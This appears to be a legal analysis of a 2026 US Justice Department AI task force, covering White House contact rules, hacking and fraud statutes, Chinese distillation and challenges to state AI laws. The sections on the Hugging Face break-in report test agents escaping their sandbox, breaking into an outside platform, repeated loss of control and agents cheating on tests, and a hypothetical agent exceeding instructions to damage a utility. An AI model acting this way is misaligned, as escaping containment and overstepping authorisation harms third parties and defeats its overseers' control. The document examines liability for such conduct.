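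The rules also limit who can start such a conversation. At the White House, only the president, the vice president, the White House counsel or a deputy counsel may do so. At the department, only the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General may, though the Associate Attorney General may join in civil cases.

Neither chair of the task force may start a conversation with the White House about a criminal case. Woodward can take part in one about a civil case, but Weiss can't start one. Blanche or the Deputy could start a conversation about either kind of case and then hand it to one of the chairs, but would have to keep monitoring it. The rules for policy are looser. Woodward's office can make the first contact with the White House counsel's office, and the two offices can then authorize their staffs to continue. These rules allow regular meetings on AI policy as long as nobody brings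 up a case.

These rules fit the SI Force badly. They define the White House as the Executive Office of the President, which includes the president's closest staff, such as Susie Wiles. Clayton and the other three leaders of the SI Force work in agencies outside it. Clayton could argue that a call from him is routine contact between agencies, even though his group reports to Wiles and Trump. Treating it that way would defeat the purpose of the rules, which Garland wrote to guard against both direct and indirect influence. The task force would do better to treat the SI Force as part of the White House. The rules already allow Vance, whom Carter lists as an SI Force member, to raise a case with Blanche.

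A national security exception also lets the national security adviser and National Security Council staff talk to the department more freely about foreign threats, provided that senior officials on both sides know about it. In the Larkfield case, they could ask the National Security Division about the foreign intelligence service. The exception doesn't name the SI Force, and it doesn't cover cases already in court or, except in emergencies, domestic matters without a foreign connection. An investigation into an American AI company for defrauding its customers would normally fall under the stricter rules.

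It is less certain whether officials still follow these rules. In October 2025 Tysen Duva, then the nominee to head the Criminal Division, told senators he believed the administration had rescinded them. He added that a new policy was "forthcoming", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ to Soon Update Policy on Contacts With White House* (2025). Two days later he corrected himself in a letter, saying the policy "has not been rescinded".

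However, an early 2025 White House memo set out the president's broad ability to discuss matters with the Attorney General. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Criminal Chief Pick Misspoke to Senate on White House Policy* points out that the two sets of rules may be inconsistent. In late October 2026, the Department of Justice still listed the manual chapter as last changed in April 2022. Garland's rules therefore appear to remain formally in force, though an unpublished instruction could have changed what officials do.

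Even a policy that everyone follows can't stop a president who wants to intervene. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president is immune from prosecution for discussing investigations with Justice Department officials. In September 2025, without a liaison office, Trump used Truth Social to urge Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against several opponents, including former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Within three weeks a prosecutor had obtained indictments of both. A judge dismissed the indictments that November because the prosecutor held her post unlawfully.

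The link to the SI Force matters more for quieter kinds of influence, such as the choice of priorities. Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* reports that another of the department's task forces, Joint Task Force Vanguard, began in March 2026 in response to a White House directive. The outlet calls the directive a crackdown on Trump's political opponents, whereas the White House presents it as a response to political violence. The contacts rules allow a president to set priorities, but a priority can be so narrow that its target is obvious. If the SI Force asked for more cases about "unsafe model releases" in a week when only one company had released a model, the request would single out that company without naming it.

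Sharing information about a case can do damage too, even if no one asks for a particular result. In September 2020 Attorney General William Barr told Trump about an investigation into nine discarded military ballots in Pennsylvania, and Trump talked about it on the radio the next day. The investigation ended without charges. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General has recommended that the department consider clarifying what officials may disclose when the policy lets them discuss a case with the White House. A leak about an investigation of an AI company could move its share price and prompt suspects to delete logs.

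The link could also protect prosecutors. Under the manual, an employee who gets an improper call from the White House must redirect it to the right official. A prosecutor in Phoenix who hears from someone at the SI Force can now pass the call to the task force, which can refuse to discuss the case or send the question to Blanche. This protects prosecutors only if the chairs are willing to refuse. Blanche, who would make the final decision, used to be the president's personal lawyer.

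### Guidance on prosecutions

The task force is also supposed to prepare guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. New technology or a run of similar cases might prompt new guidance. The chairs can draft it, but prosecutors have to follow it only if someone with authority over them, such as Blanche, adopts it. Blanche adopted the guidance on companies in December.

The December guidance doesn't settle when to charge an individual. One difficult case is a person who tells an AI agent to "get me the data" without expecting it to break into a network. Prosecutors would need to show what the person knew and intended, and two offices might reach different conclusions from the same chat log. Guidance could list evidence to look for, such as earlier warnings from the software or attempts to hide its activity.

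A supervisor could discipline a prosecutor who ignored the task force's guidance, but a defendant who showed the violation would have trouble getting the charges dismissed, given *United States v. Caceres* (1979). The Supreme Court held in that case that a court did not have to exclude recordings just because tax agents had broken their agency's own rules in making them.

### Companies' safeguards

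Geekweek Interia reports that the task force will assess whether companies have suitable protections against misuse. The department has no general power to inspect AI companies, so without an investigation the task force can only ask them for information. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand records, and the Civil Division has similar tools for certain civil investigations.

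The assessments will therefore mostly take place in cases that are already open. If a company's AI agent had helped customers launder money, for example, prosecutors would consider whether the company had tried to prevent the crime when deciding whether to charge it, settle or drop the matter. The department said prosecutors will use its December guidance to evaluate companies, which suggests that the task force will write the questions and the prosecutors on each case will judge the answers.

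The chairs seem to want more than that. When the department announced the task force, Weiss said that it had a responsibility to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response", according to J News Network. No general federal law requires AI companies to send the Justice Department regular reports on risk. Prosecutors can get them through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the government files charges but agrees to drop them later if the company keeps its promises. A company that isn't facing charges has little reason to sign one. Boeing had to report on its compliance program under such an agreement in 2021, and in 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the terms.

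### Advice on future rules

The last function, advising on future regulation, has the weakest support in the press accounts. Geekweek Interia attributes it to the Justice Department rather than to the task force specifically. The advice is meant to help American technology develop and avoid excessive limits on American companies. The White House, another agency or Congress might ask for it but would not have to follow it. It could range from comments on a draft to proposed wording for a new crime.

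The task force can't take its advice straight to Congress. Under the department's manual, the Office of Legislative Affairs has to approve contacts with members and their staff, including help drafting bills. It also manages the review of the department's position, which involves the White House budget office. If a Senate committee asked Weiss for his view of an AI bill, he would have to send the request to Legislative Affairs first. Under the manual, department staff also may not campaign for or against state legislation without approval, which would restrict the lawyers who used to work on challenges to state AI laws.

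Prosecutors are well placed to give such advice because failed cases show them where the law has gaps. But the task force's advice starts from a preference for light regulation. The Attorney General's January memorandum creating the AI Litigation Task Force (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026) likewise included Trump's line that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

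A bill that required developers to keep their agents' activity logs for a year would test this. The logs would be excellent evidence in a case like Larkfield's, and the prosecutors in Pittsburgh and Phoenix would probably want the law. The developers would object to the cost of storing the data and the risk of hackers stealing it. The task force would have to decide whether a burden that helps solve crimes is still "excessive".

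## The laws available against AI misuse

The October memorandum creates no offense, so the task force must rely on crimes and civil claims that Congress has already defined. In late September, Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it," and pointed to existing rules (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). He is mostly right about people who use AI to commit familiar crimes, but his case is weaker when an AI system breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

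### The wrongdoers the department names

The task force mainly targets foreign states, transnational criminal organizations and fraudsters. Belonging to one of these groups is not in itself a crime under the statutes discussed here, so prosecutors still have to show that each person's actions violated a law.

When foreign states are involved, prosecutors usually charge individuals. In 2014 a grand jury indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Such charges mainly make it risky for the accused to travel. On 13 October 2026, the day Blanche signed the memorandum, the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against North Korean schemes to fund the regime through remote IT jobs at American companies. The schemes affected more than 70 companies. A worker who lies about his identity to get a salary can be guilty of wire fraud,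 whether or not he used AI to write his résumé.

Scam networks are the obvious example of transnational criminal organizations. On 24 November the Justice Department (2026) reported that a crackdown on scammers had targeted more than 800 defendants since March.

Prosecutors can bring fraud charges against people who exaggerate how much their companies' products use AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors. They alleged that he had said AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

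### What the government must prove

Most crimes require an act and a mental state. The table lists both for the main laws the task force can use. The entry for computer intrusion covers the most common offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law.

| Law | What the defendant did | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion (18 USC 1030) | Entered a computer without authorization, or a part of it that was off limits, and obtained information | Intended the unauthorized access |
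| Wire fraud (18 USC 1343) | Carried out a scheme to get money or property through important lies, using interstate electronic communications | Intended to defraud |
| Trade secret theft (18 USC 1832) | Took, copied or received a trade secret connected to a product or service in interstate commerce | Acted knowingly, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm |
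| Economic espionage (18 USC 1831) | Took, copied or received a trade secret | Acted knowingly, and intended or knew that a foreign government or its agent would benefit |
| Export control offenses (50 USC 4819) | Exported controlled goods, software or technology without a required license | Acted willfully, knowing that the conduct was illegal |
| False Claims Act (31 USC 3729) | Made a false claim for government money, or a false statement that mattered to one | Knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth |

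Prosecutors must prove the crimes beyond a reasonable doubt. The False Claims Act is a civil law, so the government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. It can then recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Reckless disregard is enough, which makes the act the easiest of these laws to use against a careless company. However, the claim must involve government money.

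The hacking law also has separate offenses for causing damage, such as wiping files or shutting down a network, but none of them punishes carelessness alone. One covers a person who intentionally gets in without authorization and recklessly causes damage. Another covers a person who sends out harmful code with intent to cause damage.

Authorization can also be hard to determine. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the hacking conviction of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for money, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The Justice Department's manual, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

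To convict someone of an export crime, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew which regulation he was breaking. The Commerce Department can impose civil fines for export violations without proving such knowledge.

### Chinese firms and the outputs of American models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, a firm might put millions of programming questions to an American model and train its own model to give the same answers.

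The agencies' accusation is not a criminal charge. Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Prosecutors would therefore have to show that a firm committed a crime in obtaining the models' answers.

Prosecutors could probably prove the copying. An American developer keeps records of who sent which questions, and a firm that trains a model on millions of answers does so deliberately. It is harder to say what the firm stole.

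Trade secret law fits distillation poorly. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can be a trade secret, but distillation uses the answers that the developer gives to any customer. Congress also excluded reverse engineering from the statute's definition of "improper means". Prosecutors could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a civil case in which the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court might apply the same reasoning to a model's answers, but relying on it in a criminal case would be risky.

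Economic espionage is harder still to prove, because prosecutors would also need to show that the people involved intended or knew that China's government, or a body it controls, would benefit. Proof that a Chinese company wanted a better product would not be enough.

Whether the hacking law applies depends on how the firm got its accounts. After *Van Buren*, a customer with a valid account probably doesn't break that law by asking questions for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would have a better case if the developer had banned the firm and it had returned through disguised accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company had broken the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

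But the same court recently ruled against Amazon in a dispute with some of the same features. The AI company Perplexity had let its customers' shopping agent keep visiting Amazon's site after Amazon objected, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected that order. Prosecutors therefore can't assume that ignoring an objection will always count as hacking.

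Wire fraud looks like the best charge against a firm that lied. If the firm gave false names or hid its location to open accounts, payment records and internet addresses might prove it. It is more doubtful whether the firm obtained property. A firm that paid full price would argue that the developer lost only control over who used its answers. *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) gives that argument some support, because the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information needed for a business decision is not enough for wire fraud. Prosecutors would reply that the developer sells its answers, so the firm obtained something of value through a lie. *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) would help them, because the Court held that wire fraud doesn't require intent to cause a financial loss.

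Export controls are poorly suited to answers that a chatbot gives to the public, but the administration has used its export powers boldly. In June it used them to force Anthropic to make its most advanced models no longer publicly available, according to the legal publication Lawfare. This put pressure on an American company without requiring a prosecutor to prove to a jury that anyone had willfully broken the law.

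Smuggled chips may be a simpler basis for a case than distillation. If a Chinese firm trained its model on smuggled hardware, prosecutors could charge the smugglers without deciding whether distillation is theft. They already have experience with such cases. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment accusing three men of conspiring to divert American-assembled servers with advanced AI technology to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

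Even a strong case might never reach trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an executive who stayed there could ignore the charges.

### Break-ins by people who use AI agents

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The law addresses these attacks much better than it addresses distillation.

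Suppose a man tells an AI agent to get into a water utility's network and copy its customer records. He has the mental state the hacking law requires because he meant to enter a computer he had no right to enter, even though software chose the method and typed the commands. If anything, the use of an agent makes such a case more urgent for prosecutors, because the priorities in Trump's June executive order cover anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", as quoted by the legal news site Above the Law.

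If the agent goes beyond the man's request and shuts down the utility's pumps while looking for the records, he probably couldn't avoid liability by saying that he never wanted that. The law covers reckless damage that follows an intentional break-in, and a less serious offense covers damage that the intruder didn't foresee, as long as there was also a loss.

Courts rejected a similar excuse long before AI agents. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a self-copying program, that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the early internet. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to get into other people's computers, but not that he intended to damage them.

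The defendant's identity is usually the most doubtful part of such a case. Investigators may be able to show exactly what an agent did without knowing who gave it instructions. An intruder can rent servers under a false name and run the agent from a country that won't extradite him. If he uses a commercial model, its developer may have account records and the text of his instructions, but there may be no such records to subpoena if he runs a downloaded model on his own machine.

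Prosecutors would have trouble charging a model's developer with aiding a user's crime. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a defendant is guilty of aiding a crime only if they intended to help it happen. A company that offers a model to the public usually doesn't intend that, even if it knows some customers are criminals.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November.

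The physical element of the crime would be easy to prove. The agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission and obtained information. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime.

Intent is the obstacle to a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Johnson reports that no one at OpenAI directed, asked or even suggested that the agents hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told him that he would "not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also cites legal experts who said that a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden.

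But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution, though, adds a person who knew he was breaking into Hugging Face, and prosecutors lack a defendant whose knowledge the law could hold against him.

The Morris case doesn't fill the gap either. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, and only the scale of the damage surprised him, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents. Above the Law argues that OpenAI's test doesn't look criminally reckless, comparing it to a crash test in which engineers disable the brakes on purpose. California says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. If the state is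 right, the crash-test comparison is too generous. But those facts would show only recklessness or negligence, and the hacking law requires intentional access.

### What counts as knowing after several incidents

The excuse that nobody knew what the agents could do gets weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could claim surprise. After the second or third, he argued, a company would at least know what its agents might do. There is some support for his argument in California's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

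Kajunju's argument is persuasive as a matter of common sense, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for a hacking charge. First, in criminal law, knowing a result roughly means being practically certain that it will happen, and knowing that agents *might* break out falls short of that. Second, a company that runs a huge number of tests may be sure that an agent will eventually attack someone, just as a builder of skyscrapers may expect that a worker will someday fall. Courts would hesitate to treat such a forecast about many projects as knowledge of one particular crime.

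Proving knowledge may also not be enough. In 1986 Congress changed the required mental state for the law's information offense from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to spare people who stumbled into someone else's files. Prosecutors would have to argue that a company intended a break-in even though it had tried to prevent one, if badly.

Their argument would be stronger if a manager saw agents attacking an outside network and let the test continue to see what happened. The manager would have known about a specific break-in and could have stopped it. The company could then no longer say that nobody knew, though whether leaving the test running amounts to intentional access is still debatable.

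### When no employee intended the crime

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), prosecutors have been able to charge a company with a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The law treats the employee's intent as the company's. A company can be guilty of a crime committed by one junior salesman, even if its executives told him not to do it.

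But someone must have a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call "scienter." Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that AI doesn't have intent in the usual legal sense. If no employee intended the break-in, there is no intent to attribute to the company.

One way around this would be to treat the AI agent itself as an employee. That is harder than the word "agent" suggests, because in law an agent is a person or organization that agrees to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Techdirt describes the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling similarly, saying that under the hacking law a person, not the software, does the "accessing". The court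 then has to work out which person, and in the Hugging Face case all the candidates lack intent.

Older rules about using someone innocent to commit a crime don't apply to OpenAI either. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* gives the example of a man who orders his dog to attack. The dog can't form intent, so the man's intent is what matters legally. The same rule would apply to someone who built a bank-robbing robot and knew what it would do, but OpenAI gave no such order.

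Prosecutors could also try to attribute the combined knowledge of different employees to the company. One engineer might know only that the agents could reach the internet, and another only that they tended to cheat on tests. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Another rejected it in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a False Claims Act case, because combining what innocent employees knew doesn't establish a guilty state of mind. Even where a court allows it, combined knowledge doesn't show that anyone intended a break-in.

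Corporate crime is easier to prove when employees lie about an incident. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data from the company. Although he hadn't wanted the hack, his response to it was deliberate. If an AI company's staff deleted logs of a break-in to mislead investigators, prosecutors could charge them with obstruction without deciding whether software can intend anything.

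False assurances made before an incident can also create legal liability. Suppose a company sells AI agents to a federal hospital and certifies that they can't reach outside networks, while its managers ignore many reports that they can. The Civil Division could sue under the False Claims Act for reckless disregard of the truth, provided the certification mattered to the government's decision to pay. It wouldn't need to show that anyone wanted the agents to escape. Lying to private customers to get their money could be wire fraud, but prosecutors would need to prove intent to defraud.

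### Negligence and state law

Negligence law doesn't require intent. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker the situation was like owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but is still responsible for locking the cage.

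The common law is stricter about tigers than Nelson suggests. The owner of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, even if he bought the best lock. Courts apply a similar rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. No court is known to have extended the rule to tests of hacking agents, but if courts did, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

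The task force can make little use of negligence law. The Justice Department has no general federal negligence law to enforce on behalf of victims. The hacking law lets victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software. The government could sue for negligence if an AI agent damaged government computers. Otherwise, negligence claims belong mostly to private victims and the states.

California sued OpenAI under two other state laws, in a case Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,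 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack, but what the company knew could still matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required proof that paint companies had known about the hazards of lead when they promoted it for use in homes. That may explain why so much of the complaint is about earlier warnings. The allegations are detailed, but no court has tested them yet.

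A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. It also cites a state law in force since January that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Even with that argument barred, the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

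### Charges so far

No federal charges credited to the task force are known as of 5 December 2026. The Department of Justice names no defendants in its December release on the task force's guidance. It presents the November figures on scammers as the result of an executive order that Trump signed on 6 March, seven months before the task force existed. The task force was less than eight weeks old on 5 December, a short time to build a complicated case, so the lack of charges is weak evidence of how it will perform.

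The Hugging Face break-in hasn't led to any known federal charges either. Techdirt repeats a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that prosecutors might have been keener to act if a Chinese company's agents had done it. That is speculation, but a company's nationality would be a troubling reason to treat it differently, since the doubt about intent would be the same.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators" (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also suggests that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Bailey is less sure that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to apply in the same way to every technology.

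Choosing the mental state required for a new crime would be hard. If Congress made operators criminally liable for every unauthorized access by their agents, a hospital could face charges because its scheduling software followed a bad link. A recklessness standard would be more sensible because it would cover a company that ignored repeated escapes but not one that had an accident despite proper precautions. Either way, a new crime couldn't apply to the July break-in, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that weren't crimes when they happened.

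## The merger of the AI Litigation Task Force

Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. In October, Blanche merged it into the Super Intelligence Task Force, which now coordinates those lawsuits as well as cases against people who misuse AI.

### The order of December 2025

Trump turned to the courts after Congress declined to block state AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into their 2025 budget bill, as the law firm Latham & Watkins recounts, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

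On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. He gave federal officials several ways to work toward one without a new statute:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and pick out those to refer to the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.
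- Agencies had to assess whether they could refuse discretionary grants to states that passed AI laws or wouldn't promise to leave existing ones unenforced.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to look for federal rules that might displace state ones.

Trump also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill had to exempt child safety laws, but he put no such limit on the lawsuits.

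The order singled out only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump complained that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

### Bondi's memorandum

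Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before her deadline, in a one-page memorandum to everyone in the department. The memorandum repeats the order's wording. The task force had the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy, and did not investigate hackers or fraudsters.

Attorney General Bondi or someone she chose would chair the group, with the Associate Attorney General as vice chair. The other members would come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, and from the Civil Division. Bondi could also add other members.

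The Solicitor General's seat mattered because that office argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court and decides whether to appeal lower-court losses, so a legal theory it wouldn't defend had little chance of succeeding in the long run. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* interprets the membership as a sign that the department would treat these suits as major constitutional cases.

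The group also had to consult four White House officials about which state laws to challenge: the White House counsel and the president's advisers on AI and cryptocurrency, on science, and on economic policy. David Sacks, the AI and crypto adviser, had already defended the order as a way to push back against "the most onerous and excessive state regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

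### Preemption without an act of Congress

Bondi listed the grounds for suing. A state law might conflict with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or be "otherwise unlawful".

An argument from preemption starts with the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. The government first has to identify the federal law that does the displacing, usually a statute or a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to write. It then has to show that this law leaves no room for the state's. There are several ways to do so:

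- Congress expressly barred the states from regulating the subject.
- Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left nothing for the states to add.
- A company can't obey both laws, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve.

The argument is hard to make for AI because Congress hasn't passed a general law on what AI developers must do. Baker Botts contrasts this with airlines and car emissions, where a court can point to a statute. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it expressly barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. The Clean Air Act sharply limits states' power to set emissions rules for new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

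An executive order is a weak basis for overriding state AI laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court took its side because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Bush the power to override state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that the enforcement priorities of federal officials don't override state laws, and a policy of keeping AI regulation light looks a lot like such a priority.

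Presidents have some constitutional power of their own, mainly in foreign affairs. The Supreme Court relied on that power in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), when it struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because the law interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. The Justice Department could argue that state AI laws hurt the country in its competition with China. But almost any state regulation of business could affect that competition, so a court that accepted the argument would let presidents override a wide range of state laws.

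A valid FCC or FTC regulation could preempt state law even without a statute that does so directly, but an agency can only use powers that Congress gave it. Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, which seems unlikely to cover how a company trains or tests a model.

The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under the theory in the December order, a state forces a company to deceive people if it makes the company change a model's truthful answers. That theory could work against a law that required false answers, but it wouldn't work against a law that required a bank to check whether its lending model rejected too many qualified women, because the bank can run that check without telling anyone anything false. Trump asked the FTC for a policy statement, which doesn't have the force of a regulation.

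The creation of the AI Litigation Task Force did not change any company's legal duties. For that to happen, according to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would first have to identify a law and refer it to the Justice Department, which would then have to sue and win an injunction from a court.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The commerce argument doesn't depend on a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

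Suppose a developer in Texas sells the same hiring software in every state, but Colorado requires one kind of bias test and another state requires a different one. Building a separate product for each state would cost too much, so the developer builds one that satisfies the strictest state. That state in effect sets the rule for the whole country. The administration has turned its complaint about this "patchwork" of state laws into a constitutional claim.

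Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. If the law treats both alike, the challenger usually has to show that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Most state AI laws treat both alike, as Colorado's does by applying equally to a developer in Denver and one in Austin.

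The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild their barns to keep selling to Californians. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit, refusing to treat a law as invalid merely because it had large effects in other states. An out-of-state AI developer with customers in Colorado is in much the same position as those farmers.

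The Justice Department left this argument out of its suit against Colorado. Its complaint doesn't mention the law's possible effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The omission is curious because so much of the December order is about the patchwork of state laws.

### The First Amendment

Bondi didn't name the First Amendment, but First Amendment claims fit under "otherwise unlawful". In the order, Trump had told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

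A challenger has to show that the state is regulating speech and identify whose speech it is. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show users as expression, but it didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to a model's answers. A developer could argue that it expresses its own views by training a model to answer in a certain way. This argument is plausible for a chatbot's political answers but much less so for a credit score.

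Courts are suspicious of laws that dictate what people say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they apply less scrutiny when a state makes businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a chatbot would probably be upheld, but a rule that a developer must publish its opinion of its own model's social effects might not be.

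The free-speech argument against state AI laws is weak where those laws regulate decisions, as many do. Rejecting a job applicant is conduct, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech just because it can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

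Another problem for the Justice Department is that the right to speak belongs to the company. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General couldn't sue over violations of individuals' constitutional rights unless Congress had authorized the suit. The department may therefore need a company to sue first. Elon Musk's xAI has done so, with mixed results. A California law that requires developers to describe their training data has survived a challenge from xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026).

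### The Colorado case

The department's one confirmed court challenge to a state AI law between January and October 2026 also came in a case that xAI had started. The company sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal district court in Denver in April, and the department moved to join the suit on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026).

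Colorado passed its AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and the businesses that use their systems must take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination".

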